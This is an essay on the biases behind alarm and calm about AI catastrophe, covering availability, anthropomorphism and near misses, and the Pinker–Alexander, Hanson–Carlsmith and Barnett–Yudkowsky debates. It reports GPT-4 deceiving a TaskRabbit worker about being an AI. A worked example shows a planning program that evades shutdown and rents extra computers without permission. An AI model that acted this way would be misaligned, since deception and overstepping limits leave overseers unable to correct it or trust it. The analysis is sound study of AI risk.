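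Gefter's correction is mostly right, but it errs slightly in the other direction. She doesn't mention that, before it lied, GPT-4 wrote that it intended to hide what it was. The record also doesn't show GPT-4 forgetting the task. When it faced a new puzzle, it proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, and the researcher overruled this. At one point she attributes the test to OpenAI's researchers. The magazine later corrected the essay's description of the humans' guidance.

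According to the record, GPT-4 lied to a person to get a task done, without anyone telling it to lie. That is some evidence about how such systems behave when honesty gets in the way of a task. Someone who became alarmed after hearing Harari should keep the alarm that rests on this evidence and give up any that came from thinking GPT-4 had devised the scheme itself.

### Disasters that are hard to picture

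Availability can also make people worry too little. If they judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples or a path leading to it, they will tend to underestimate the chance of events with no precedent. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study of people managing land on flood plains. The managers seemed to worry only about losses no larger than those from recent floods, because they found it hard to imagine a flood unlike any they had known.

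Beliefs about causes of death show a similar pattern. In Read the Sequences' *Availability*, Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study whose subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought murder was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. He suggests that people hear more about murders. If so, the same habit leads them to worry too much about one danger and too little about another.

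Tversky and Kahneman also describe a "fallacy of initiative". A chess player knows his own plans better than his opponent's, so he tends to assume the opponent will be less inventive. Someone who imagines a struggle with a highly capable AI may make the same mistake. He pictures people finding clever ways to shut the system down while it carries on with its original plan, and concludes that the people would win.

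Availability can therefore raise or lower someone's estimate, depending on what she has in mind. Someone who has just read "AI 2027" is likely to overrate that particular sequence of events, while someone who has never pictured how AI could cause a catastrophe is likely to underrate the chance of one. The second group may be much larger, since very few of the Americans Brewer and colleagues surveyed thought first of a takeover or the end of the world. But people who argue about AI risk in public have usually read several scenarios, so critics may have a better case against their alarm than against the general public's.

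An experiment could measure how much a scenario changes people's estimates. Researchers would ask everyone for the probability of AI catastrophe by a certain date, after assigning them at random to read one of the following:

- nothing;
- a detailed story that ends in catastrophe;
- a plain list of the same causal claims, without characters or dates;
- an equally detailed story in which AI turns out well.

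If people who read the catastrophe story gave higher estimates than people who read the list, vividness would explain the difference. If people who read the list gave higher estimates than people who read nothing, they probably learned of dangers they hadn't considered or found the claims persuasive. We can't tell which of these raised the Harvard audience's estimates after a talk and discussion, because nobody separated the arguments from the way the speakers presented them.

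Such an experiment still wouldn't show whose estimate was closest to the truth. For that, researchers would need forecasts they could later check. They could ask about a hundred technological or political firsts that might happen within two years, and give half the forecasters a scenario for each. If forecasters with scenarios expected far more of these events than happened, and those without were about right, critics of alarm would have good evidence that scenarios mislead people. If forecasters without scenarios expected too few, critics of calm would have the better case. Neither result would carry over exactly to AI catastrophe, which is more extreme than any event researchers could check this way.

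Readers can try a rough version of this test on themselves. Before reading a scenario, they write down their estimate. Afterwards, they list the claims in it that were new to them and that they have reason to believe. If their estimate has risen but the list is empty, they should return to their original estimate.

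## Anthropomorphism and the projection of human motives

Frightening stories about AI usually have a villain with motives, and writers and readers know human motives best. Some critics of alarm about AI think the problem goes beyond stories to a general habit of anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits or motives to something that isn't human. People explain one another's behaviour by what they want and feel, and they do the same with pets, cars and computers. A woman might expect a powerful AI to seize control because ambitious men have so often done so. If that is her only reason, she has no evidence about how an AI would behave.

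### Pinker's charge

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made this charge for more than ten years. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. He argued that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped certain testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and that a machine need not have them. He found it telling that many prophets of technology don't consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

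In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science excerpt from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because evolution is a competition. A designed system, he says, could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

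Pinker also rejects a scenario without malice, in which an AI told to make paper clips turns everything into paper clips, including our bodies. He calls such scenarios self-refuting. They assume that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that the AI can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant by an instruction. He argues that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends.

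Pinker has kept to this view. In the 2022 exchange *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, he wrote of people imagining that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In September 2026, he called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the one about paper clips, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He wrote a much longer essay on the subject in November. The satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) awarded him a point for calling intelligence "a mechanism, not an elixir".

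Pinker's argument is partly genealogical. He claims that people expect AI to seize power because they picture it as a dominant man, but he offers little evidence for this beyond the resemblance between their scenarios and human despots. He also argues that being intelligent doesn't make a system seek power. This argument is stronger, and many of the people he criticises accept its starting point, which they call the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Pinker infers that we have no reason to expect AI to seek power, whereas they infer that we have no reason to expect it to be friendly, and that a capable system with an arbitrary goal would be dangerous.

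Pinker's forecasts from the same period now look wrong. In 2015 he doubted that anyone would have the sustained economic motive to build machines that exceed the human mind. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the case for alarm, points out that the leading companies now openly aim to build AI that can do anything a person can. But Pinker's argument about AI's motives doesn't depend on how much companies invest.

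### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write "AI 2027", challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker declined, saying such debates are a spectator sport. Alexander (2026) answered Pinker's arguments and attacked his conduct in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

Pinker objected that people alarmed about AI treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander says he needs only a common-sense comparison, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model will surpass humans. He recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop failing at simple problems, such as adding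 one trophy to two. GPT-4 could solve that one, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the flow of fluids.

Alexander also defends the idea that intelligence comes in amounts. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

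This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machine intelligence will stall below ours, but it doesn't answer the charge of projection, because it is about ability rather than motives. Pinker could grant that GPT-9 will outperform everyone at everything and still ask why it would take control, and it would be projection to answer that clever people are often ambitious.

Alexander accused Pinker of dismissing people's fear of AI by attributing it to who they are. He said Pinker had claimed, or promoted others who claimed, that people fear AI only because they are male, and had made or promoted similar remarks about how they live. Pinker replied that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

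In the 2015 essay, Pinker described the imagined machines as having a male psychology, but he didn't say that only men would imagine them. The science writer Michael Shermer went further. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes his suggestion that the machines' supposed vices are projections by "the mostly male writers who concoct such dystopias". Even so, saying that people project a human psychology onto machines is a claim about those people, and Alexander is entitled to ask for evidence. But his complaint isn't evidence about AI, because Pinker could be unfair to people alarmed about AI and still be right about the machines.

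### Seeking resources without ambition

Readers of the 2022 exchange complained that Pinker had debated AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Torres points out that builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants, and that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to strike its target. These examples show that a machine can do harm without human feelings, but not why it would gather resources or avoid being shut down, both of which require the ability to plan.

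Suppose a laboratory has a program whose only job is to test as many simulated molecules as possible in 30 days. It runs on 100 computers, each of which tests 1,000 molecules a day. There is a 50% chance that the laboratory will switch it off at the end of day 10, because someone else needs the computers. The program generates plans, calculates the expected number of molecules tested under each, and carries out the plan with the highest number. It can rent another 100 computers, and it can move its work to machines that the laboratory can't switch off. Each of these takes a day.

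| Plan | Computers | Expected days of testing | Expected molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start testing at once | 100 | 20 | 2.0 million |
| Move out of reach, then test | 100 | 29 | 2.9 million |
| Rent more computers, then test | 200 | 19 | 3.8 million |
| Do both, then test | 200 | 28 | 5.6 million |

The program carries out the last plan because more computers and more time mean more molecules. It has no ambition or fear of death, and it doesn't regard the laboratory's staff as rivals. A program built to compute digits of pi or translate documents would rank the plans in the same way, because it too could do more with more computers and time.

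The result depends on the program's job and how its plans are scored. If the job were to test 1,000 molecules and stop, the program would finish in about 15 minutes, and spending a day renting computers would only delay it. The laboratory could instead subtract two million from the score of any plan that puts the program out of reach. Renting computers would then have the highest score, 3.8 million to 3.6 million. The program would no longer evade the switch, but it would still spend the laboratory's money without asking, because the scoring has no penalty for that.

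In 2015 Pinker considered an AI so good at one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it overrode human safety. He replied that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions, and that they would add safeguards as they have to table saws. People who are alarmed about AI reply that a more capable program could find plans nobody had thought to penalise, and that people might be unable to reverse the first serious failure. This disagreement is about testing and the pace of progress, and neither side's argument depends on projecting alpha-male motives onto AI.

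His argument that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant doesn't remove the problem either. The program could correctly predict that the staff would object to its plan, but this wouldn't change which plan it carried out unless their objections lowered the plan's score.

### Taking out the human words

Someone who suspects that her alarm about AI is a projection can test this by restating her reasons without words such as "want", "hate" or "dominate" and seeing which of them still hold.

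| Claim in human terms | Restated | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| It will want power | Plans that give the system more computers and access score higher for many different jobs | A claim about systems that make plans for open-ended jobs |
| It will fight for its life | Plans in which people switch it off early score lower | The same claim, applied to shutdown |
| It will hate us | Human welfare doesn't affect its score | Indifference, which could be just as dangerous |
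| It will enjoy ruling us | No restatement | Nothing |
| The machines will unite against us | Systems with the same job will choose plans that fit together | A claim that fails if their jobs conflict |

If the restated case no longer worries her, the human words were probably responsible for her alarm, and Pinker is right about her. If it still does, his genealogy explains at most part of her worry. The main points in Bensinger and colleagues' case can be restated without such words fairly easily, since none of them requires a lust for domination. The points are that AI abilities won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligent system would very likely behave in a goal-oriented way, and that it would very likely have the wrong goals.

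A claim can pass the test and still be false. Technical words may even make a weak claim sound respectable, and the term "goal-oriented" may itself rest on an assumption.

### The single-minded planner

The restated claims describe a system that compares possible futures and picks the one that scores highest on a fixed measure, and a sceptic can say that this is a projection too. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis assumes an AI has to optimise to achieve its goals reliably. Arepo, who says he is not an expert in the field, finds the thesis too vague to have made clear predictions, and thinks that its best interpretation predicts AI behaviour poorly. He also counts it among the sweeping predictions that people made before they had any data, which he says have seldom come true.

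That record would be a reason for doubt if someone counted the predictions carefully, though the result would depend on which predictions they included.

The sceptic's better point is that we can describe any consistent behaviour as pursuing a goal. We can say that a kettle maximises the number of times it switches off at 100°C, but we don't expect it to secure its electricity supply. The prediction that an AI will seek resources follows only if the system actually compares long-term outcomes and its task is open-ended. Anyone alarmed by that prediction needs evidence that advanced AI will meet both conditions.

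It isn't obvious whom the planner is a projection of, because real people have many goals, get bored and change their minds. The planner is closer to the ideal agent of economic theory, who always makes the best possible move. The economist Robin Hanson uses such agents to argue for calm, so a critic who rejects them as unrealistic must also give up some reassuring arguments.

Researchers could settle part of this with experiments that give AI agents long tasks, leave spare computers within reach, and vary whether extra computers would help. The thesis predicts that agents would take the computers only when doing so helped. If agents took them regardless, or never, researchers would need another theory.

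### What 81 papers assumed

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report in *AI going rogue?* that academic writing on AI and existential risk contains plenty of anthropomorphism. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 items on the subject. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers in English, and at least two of the three read each one.

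They found that a considerable proportion of the papers linked loss of control to AI acquiring mental states such as consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, usually without showing how AI could acquire them. One author expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". This claim does badly on the restatement test because, without the awareness of death, it gives no reason to expect new behaviour.

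Bareis and colleagues use a broad notion of anthropomorphism that also covers comparing machines with people, as in the Turing test and contests at chess or Go. But comparing a machine's abilities with a person's doesn't attribute human traits to the machine. For example, they discuss another paper that defines dangerous systems as ones superior to humans at things like planning, persuasion and hacking. Whether or not that is a good definition, it doesn't attribute human motives to machines.

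The sample also leaves out books and blogs, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge dominate the debate. The review is therefore little evidence about whether Alexander or Yudkowsky projects human motives onto AI. It also can't show what caused the writers' beliefs, since someone may use a human metaphor for a conclusion she reached another way. It does support one of the sceptic's complaints, that writers in this literature tend to treat AI as a stand-alone agent, ignoring the companies and institutions around it.

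### Expecting decency

If intelligence does not come with any particular goals, it does not come with kindness either. Someone who feels that a very intelligent machine would naturally be wise and humane is projecting human motives just as much as someone who expects a tyrant. So is someone who assumes that a machine, like most people, would stop when it saw that others were upset.

Pinker's remark about "female lines" comes close to this mistake, since it replaces one human model with another. He could fairly reply that he was only pointing to a possibility others had ignored. His claim that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would also avoid "elementary blunders of misunderstanding" is harder to defend as a reason for comfort. We expect a person who understands a request to carry it out in the right spirit because most people we deal with are motivated by some goodwill.

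People can make the same error with chatbots. Developers train chatbots to be polite, yet someone who reads "I'm so sorry you're going through this" may feel that something kind wrote it. Suppose that after the same training, a model with good aims would be polite 99% of the time and one with bad aims 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a polite reply is then about 1.01, which is almost no evidence of good aims. A model's behavior is much better evidence when it could do better at its task by deceiving someone and has no sign that anyone is checking.

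### The machine as a hostile stranger

Hanson traces alarm to almost the opposite mistake, seeing AI as too *unlike* us. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he describes "othering", the old habit of marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination because it seems dangerously different. He attributes part of the fear of AI to prejudice against "a metal mind" and part to a fear of change, which is stronger where we know less. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes a general rule of thumb that makes people warier of creatures that differ more from us.

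Quillette's *Irrational AI nxiety* (2017) suggests that such a rule might have come from a time before courts and laws, when strangers were always a potential threat. Even an abandoned campsite could frighten people because it meant outsiders had been there.

If alarm does come from this source, it is a poor guide to probabilities. Running away from ten harmless campsites wastes a little time, but failing to run from a hostile one can be fatal. People can therefore benefit from being quick to flee, even if their fear makes an attack feel far more likely than it is. Such fear might justify some caution about AI, but it can't support a high p(doom).

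The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's argument roughly as follows:

1. Alarmed people fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, seize property and fill the future with things of no value.
2. AIs are not in fact more likely to do this.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards our own group.

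The whole argument depends on step 2. Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder. You would be right to fear Bob gaining power, and that wouldn't be prejudice. So Hanson has to show that AIs will be about as safe as people before he can dismiss the fear of them as othering. If he can show that, he has answered the fear directly and hardly needs a genealogical argument about where it comes from.

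Hanson supports step 2 by arguing that companies will shape AIs to think and act roughly like people, so that they fit into human jobs, and that laws will restrain AIs as they restrain us. He describes a process that would make AIs resemble us, so his argument isn't mere projection. But Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs that fit into the economy to AIs with human-like values. He also doubts that laws would protect people if AIs held most of the hard power.

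A dislike of machine minds also doesn't seem to explain the fears of the people most alarmed about AI. Carlsmith notes that people such as Yudkowsky generally care about the welfare of any AI that can feel, and don't mind that it is made of silicon.

Hanson also argues that human values will drift over the generations until our descendants seem alien to us. Carlsmith takes this argument more seriously, and the argument suggests a way to look for partiality. Someone alarmed about AI could imagine a future in which human descendants, with no AI involved, cared about nothing she values. If that future doesn't trouble her but the same outcome under AI appals her, Hanson may be right that her alarm comes from partiality.

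A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that people tend to see an out-group as more united than it is. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they have different interests, and each person who hears of a plot might expose it. AIs might have the same difficulty. Another commenter replies that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably on our side. If they aren't, people could lose control even if the AIs never band together.

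### Does seeing a mind bring fear or trust?

Pinker's and Hanson's accounts can both be true, since an enemy tribe is both human and strange. But they suggest different experimental results. If alarm comes from attributing human psychology to AI, people who see more of a mind in a machine should fear it more, whereas if alarm comes from strangeness, machines that seem more human should be less frightening.

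When psychologists study whether people see a mind in something, they usually measure how much agency and experience people attribute to it. Agency is the capacity to plan, remember and control one's behaviour, and experience is the capacity to feel pain, pleasure or fear. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews studies of both. In one, people rated a social robot's agency roughly between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but gave it only about as much experience as a dead person. In another, people gave each of eight real systems, including Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, less agency than a frog.

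These ratings don't fit the idea that people routinely imagine machines with human passions. But *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that indirect measures, such as how people predict a robot's behaviour, often disagree with what people say when asked whether it has a mind. Someone might sincerely deny that AI has desires and still expect it to behave like a rival.

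The evidence on fear is mixed. The same paper cites work in which media portrayals shaped how much mind people saw in machines, which was associated with trust and willingness to collaborate. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites a study in which people had both positive and negative attitudes towards robots they saw as having minds. So attributing a mind to a machine doesn't simply make people afraid of it. Attitudes to robots also differ from beliefs about extinction. To test Pinker's causal premise, researchers would have to vary how human an AI seems and then ask people for their p(doom).

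There is better evidence that impressions of a mind can come from something other than the machine. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience*, people attribute more mind to a robot after imagining someone treating it kindly, and attribute mind and a capacity for pain to digital avatars that someone has harmed. Imagining kindness doesn't change the robot, so anyone who bases a forecast on a sense that there is "someone in there", whether menacing or friendly, should trust that sense less.

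### Machines that learn from people

Pinker's contrast between evolved minds and designed ones suits language models less well than the systems he had in view in 2015, such as a device for driving a car. People who bargain, flatter, hold grudges and try to keep their jobs wrote much of the text that language models are trained on. To predict what a cornered person will write next, a model has to capture something of how cornered people behave. It could therefore acquire human-like tendencies without evolving or anyone designing them in. This effect wouldn't depend on stories about AI, which are only a small part of the training text.

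GPT-4, for example, gave a TaskRabbit worker the excuse that it had a vision impairment. Someone who had predicted a human-sounding excuse because the model had learned from human writing would have been reasoning from how developers made the model.

Alexander's 2026 letter offers a parallel from the study of ability. The models that are best at one intellectual task tend to be best at others, though a critic might once have dismissed the expectation of a general factor of intelligence in machines as a projection from human IQ tests. This shows that a resemblance to people can be real, and that researchers have to look for it in each system. It doesn't show that models acquire human motives, or that human text produced the pattern.

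The tendencies AIs learn from human writing could support calm as easily as alarm, because that writing is full of kindness and scruple as well as ambition. It is also unclear whether safety requires human-like motives. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, and he presents this as a criticism of a central argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If their alarm depends on AI motives being alien, Pinker's charge that alarmed people imagine a machine too much like a man doesn't fit them well.

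Someone who expects human-like behaviour from AI can check whether her expectation is based on how the AI was trained. She can ask what she would expect from an equally capable system trained only on protein structures or chess games. If she would expect the same pride, resentment or kindness from that system, her reason for expecting them from a chatbot can't be that it was trained on human text.

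## Familiarity with harmless systems as the source of calm

A man who drafts his letters with a chatbot and finds talk of extinction faintly ridiculous can defend his calm by saying that he has used AI hundreds of times and it has never harmed him. Critics reply that the safety he feels with helpful assistants has spread to very different systems, which may outthink him and work for weeks without anyone checking what they do.

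This charge is harder to judge than the charge that films cause alarm, because a chatbot is a real AI system. It behaves as it does partly because of how developers train it, and they may train much stronger systems in similar ways. His experience with chatbots is therefore evidence about AI. The critic has to show that this evidence is weak when applied to the systems in dispute, or that his calm goes beyond what it supports.

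He could have become calm in several ways. People get used to a hazard that hasn't hurt them, take a lucky escape as proof that they were safe, and struggle to take seriously something that has never happened. Most research on these habits concerns floods, storms and earthquakes, so a critic also has to argue that the results apply to AI.

### Getting used to a hazard

People who live through a hazard with little harm may expect little harm from the next one. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes this as normalisation. The study gives the example of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, after which residents who had suffered little damage tended to expect little harm from later shocks. They knew about the danger, but it had come to seem familiar and manageable.

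Those residents had some reason for their confidence. Aftershocks are usually weaker than the main earthquake, and a house that survives a strong shock will probably survive a weaker one. With AI the order is reversed, because people get used to weak systems before companies build stronger ones.

Experience can also make people more worried. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior in the US* followed people living on the Gulf Coast. Each additional bad experience of a tropical cyclone, such as an injury or damage to the home, was associated with a 3.78% increase in their sense of personal risk. The association with their ratings of the risk from future cyclones was small and not statistically significant. Someone whose AI agent has deleted a year of his files may likewise become warier of agents, but nobody can learn about extinction by experiencing it.

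To tell whether habit explains the letter writer's calm, we can compare it with what he has learned. He learned from his first few letters that the chatbot is useful and polite, though politeness is poor evidence of good aims. He learned almost nothing more about danger from the thousandth, because a system drafting a letter has little to gain by misbehaving. If he is much calmer after a thousand letters than after ten, the extra calm probably comes from habit.

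### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. If only luck separates a near miss from a failure, the manager deserves the same rating for both.

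In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that a near miss lowers the risk people feel without necessarily lowering the probability they would calculate. Similarly, an AI researcher might keep giving a p(doom) of 10% after several alarming incidents that ended well, while growing less worried and taking fewer precautions. A survey of p(doom) alone wouldn't detect the change.

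Expertise does not seem to protect people from the effect. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes experiments from 2011 on members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. Even with information suggesting that the risk was high, both groups bought less flood insurance after a near miss, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

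People underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to an abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Dillon's *Close encounters*, an overview of this research, contrasts this with seeing a near miss as a disaster that "almost happened". For example, a family whose house escaped a mudslide because of where some trees stood can conclude that the house is safe or that they were lucky.

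Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared these interpretations in a hurricane experiment. People told of an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people told nothing or people told of a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, but no more willing to take risks. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014), summarising the research in *Interpreting Near Misses*, writes that people who hear that luck saved them take about as many precautions as people who hear nothing, so stressing luck only cancels the false reassurance.

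Most of these experiments used imaginary storms, and real storms may affect people's later decisions less. In July 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year, the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions, according to a study Dillon cites.

### When a near miss should reassure

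Treating a near miss as good news can be reasonable. Sandman explains that it depends on whether people know how often near misses turn into accidents. Suppose a safety engineer knows that one near miss in a hundred at her plant ends in an explosion. If the plant has 50 near misses this year instead of the usual five, she should expect 0.5 explosions instead of 0.05, so each near miss is a warning to her.

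For a worker who has no idea of the ratio, however, each near miss without an explosion suggests that explosions are rare. Suppose he starts by treating every ratio as equally likely. After *n* near misses and no explosions, he should put the probability that the next one ends in an explosion at 1/(*n* + 2). That is 33% after one near miss, 20% after three and about 1% after a hundred. He has good reason to feel safer after a hundred, but very little after three.

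Nobody knows how often a loss of control over an AI agent would lead to catastrophe, so people are closer to the worker's position than to the engineer's. They also face a problem the worker doesn't, because agents keep getting stronger and that frequency may change as they do. We could learn a lot about weak agents from a hundred harmless escapes and still not know how dangerous an escape by the next generation would be.

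The research on near misses doesn't explain the letter writer's calm, because his letters never came close to causing a disaster. It applies better to people who see things go wrong, such as developers and regulators. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, discusses the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured several people in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they systematically ignored or discounted the incidents.

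### Finding the unprecedented absurd

Some people who haven't used AI much or followed its failures are calm about it simply because they find the idea of extinction absurd. Sandman points out that nobody in a company's current workforce has ever died in an accident, and that until the day people die, their experience suggests they are immortal. Similarly, nobody alive has seen a technology wipe out humanity, and this would be true however great the danger was.

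A sense of absurdity has some value. Someone can rightly laugh at the idea that his kettle will attack him without studying kettles first. But the feeling draws on past experience, so it's most reliable about things that don't change. Gyges, who argues against alarm in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, writes that ten years ago nobody could convey what they meant and wanted to a computer, and that now they can. Plenty of people in 2016 would have found that prospect absurd. Gyges uses the change as a reason for optimism, but it also suggests that people's sense of what AI could never do has been a poor guide.

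A person may also find a danger absurd because he pictures an absurd version of it. In October 2026 Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, told the journalist Claire Lehmann that people fear AI systems will "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He called this "complete and absolute nonsense" (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). His ridicule works well against the idea of machines that wake up and rebel, but it doesn't address the danger of a program that rents extra computers because its plans then score higher.

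Kaplan is calm about extinction, but he doesn't make the mistake that critics of calm describe, of simply extending that calm from chatbots to all other AI. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says that agents, which can act as well as talk, are different. He also worries about cybersecurity and about who is liable when an AI product does harm.

### Does using AI make people calmer?

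If the debunking of calm is right, people who use AI should come to see it as less dangerous. Vicsek and Pinter's interviews offer a little support, since the later group of Budapest students, many of them ChatGPT users, relied more on their own experience than the earlier group did. This shows that use can change what people draw on when they think about AI, but not that it made anyone calmer. The later group had also seen three more years of news, which could explain some of the difference.

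A survey that only compared chatbot users with non-users could mislead. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are worried about AI, that 30% of the worried people and 70% of the others take up chatbots, and that using a chatbot changes nobody's mind. The survey would find that 30% of users are worried, compared with 70% of non-users. The gap would exist because worried people were less likely to take up chatbots, but a critic might conclude that chatbots had lulled their users.

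Following the same people over time would help, because researchers could see whether worry fell after someone began using AI. But people often start because of a new job or an enthusiastic friend, and either could itself change their opinion. A better study would give a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users free access to a chatbot, then ask everyone some months later about the risk from today's chatbots and, separately, the risk from much more capable systems that act on their own.

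The second question matters most. If users lowered only their estimate of the risk from chatbots, they would be learning correctly from experience. If they lowered their estimate for autonomous systems just as much, that would be evidence for the critics' view that experience with chatbots makes people too calm about other systems. The experiment could also compare users whose assistant only writes text with users whose assistant can spend money or change files. The second group would have seen at least some of what agents do when they can cause harm.

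### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Russell remarks that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have been useful to the chicken. People who are alarmed about AI sometimes compare the rest of us to the chicken, because each day of helpful service from AI makes us more confident that it is safe, and we may be most confident just before a catastrophe.

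The story shows that a long run of good days can be misleading, but not that the run is worthless as evidence or that we are like the chicken. A pet parrot is also fed every day, and its owner never kills it. Russell's readers know that the chicken will be killed, but people who use AI don't know whether their situation is like the chicken's or the parrot's. Anyone could use the same story to argue against trusting bridges, vaccines or their own parents.

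Even simple induction would have left the chicken less confident than the story suggests. Suppose it begins by treating every possible daily chance of a meal as equally likely, and then eats on each of its first 50 days. It should be 98% confident of a meal the next day, but only about 50% confident (51/101) of a meal on all of the next 50 days. A record is much better evidence about the next day than about a period as long as the record itself.

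Better evidence would have helped the chicken more than giving up on evidence. Daily meals are almost equally likely whether the owner is keeping the chicken as a pet or raising it for meat, so they hardly help to tell which is true. If the chicken had noticed that the owner weighed it every week, or that older birds kept disappearing, it would have had reason to worry. Seeing twenty-year-old chickens in the yard would have given it good reason to relax.

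An AI system's ability to draft a good letter is little evidence that AI is safe, just as a daily meal is little evidence to a chicken that the farmer won't kill it. It is stronger evidence when an agent passes up an easy chance to cheat unobserved.

Even a large record can measure the wrong thing. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes an AI model that helped decide which patients should receive extra care, using the cost of their treatment as a stand-in for how ill they were. The developers were explicitly worried about bias but didn't see that the stand-in hid it. A company that judged an agent's safety by the number of customer complaints could make a similar mistake, because customers can't complain about problems they don't notice.

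### The demand for predictions

The best case for trusting present experience is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a November 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues that answers a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that AIs built by today's methods will have strange preferences that nobody intended, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about how today's methods work should make testable predictions about today's models. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, nobody can check it in time. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

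They then argue that the available evidence is encouraging. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and give it new tools and powers. Yet people rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone. Models also became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in advance that an AI's friendly manner proves little, since developers train a model over and over until it sounds friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer by comparing the AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

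A claim that someone has a hidden motive does need evidence. But we trust the coworker largely because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison their colleagues, and we have no such record for systems more capable than us. AI systems are also trained through many adjustments until they behave as desired, whereas nobody adjusted the coworker's brain thousands of times until she handed out cookies. The example is convincing because it relies on what we know about people, and whether that knowledge applies to AI is the matter in dispute.

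The essay's argument about training gives a better reason to generalise from present systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which shaped humans to have children, yet humans invented contraception. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which holds very little of what the brain contains. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train a model, directly adjusts every one of the model's internal numbers. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like a child's upbringing. A child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably grow up to think so too.

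S.K., who published a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, objects that people raised to condemn sex outside marriage have often had it anyway. This is a reasonable objection, since a value someone has absorbed may not control what they do under temptation. Gradient descent would still give developers more influence over a model than evolution had over us, but the objection suggests testing that influence by looking at how models behave under temptation.

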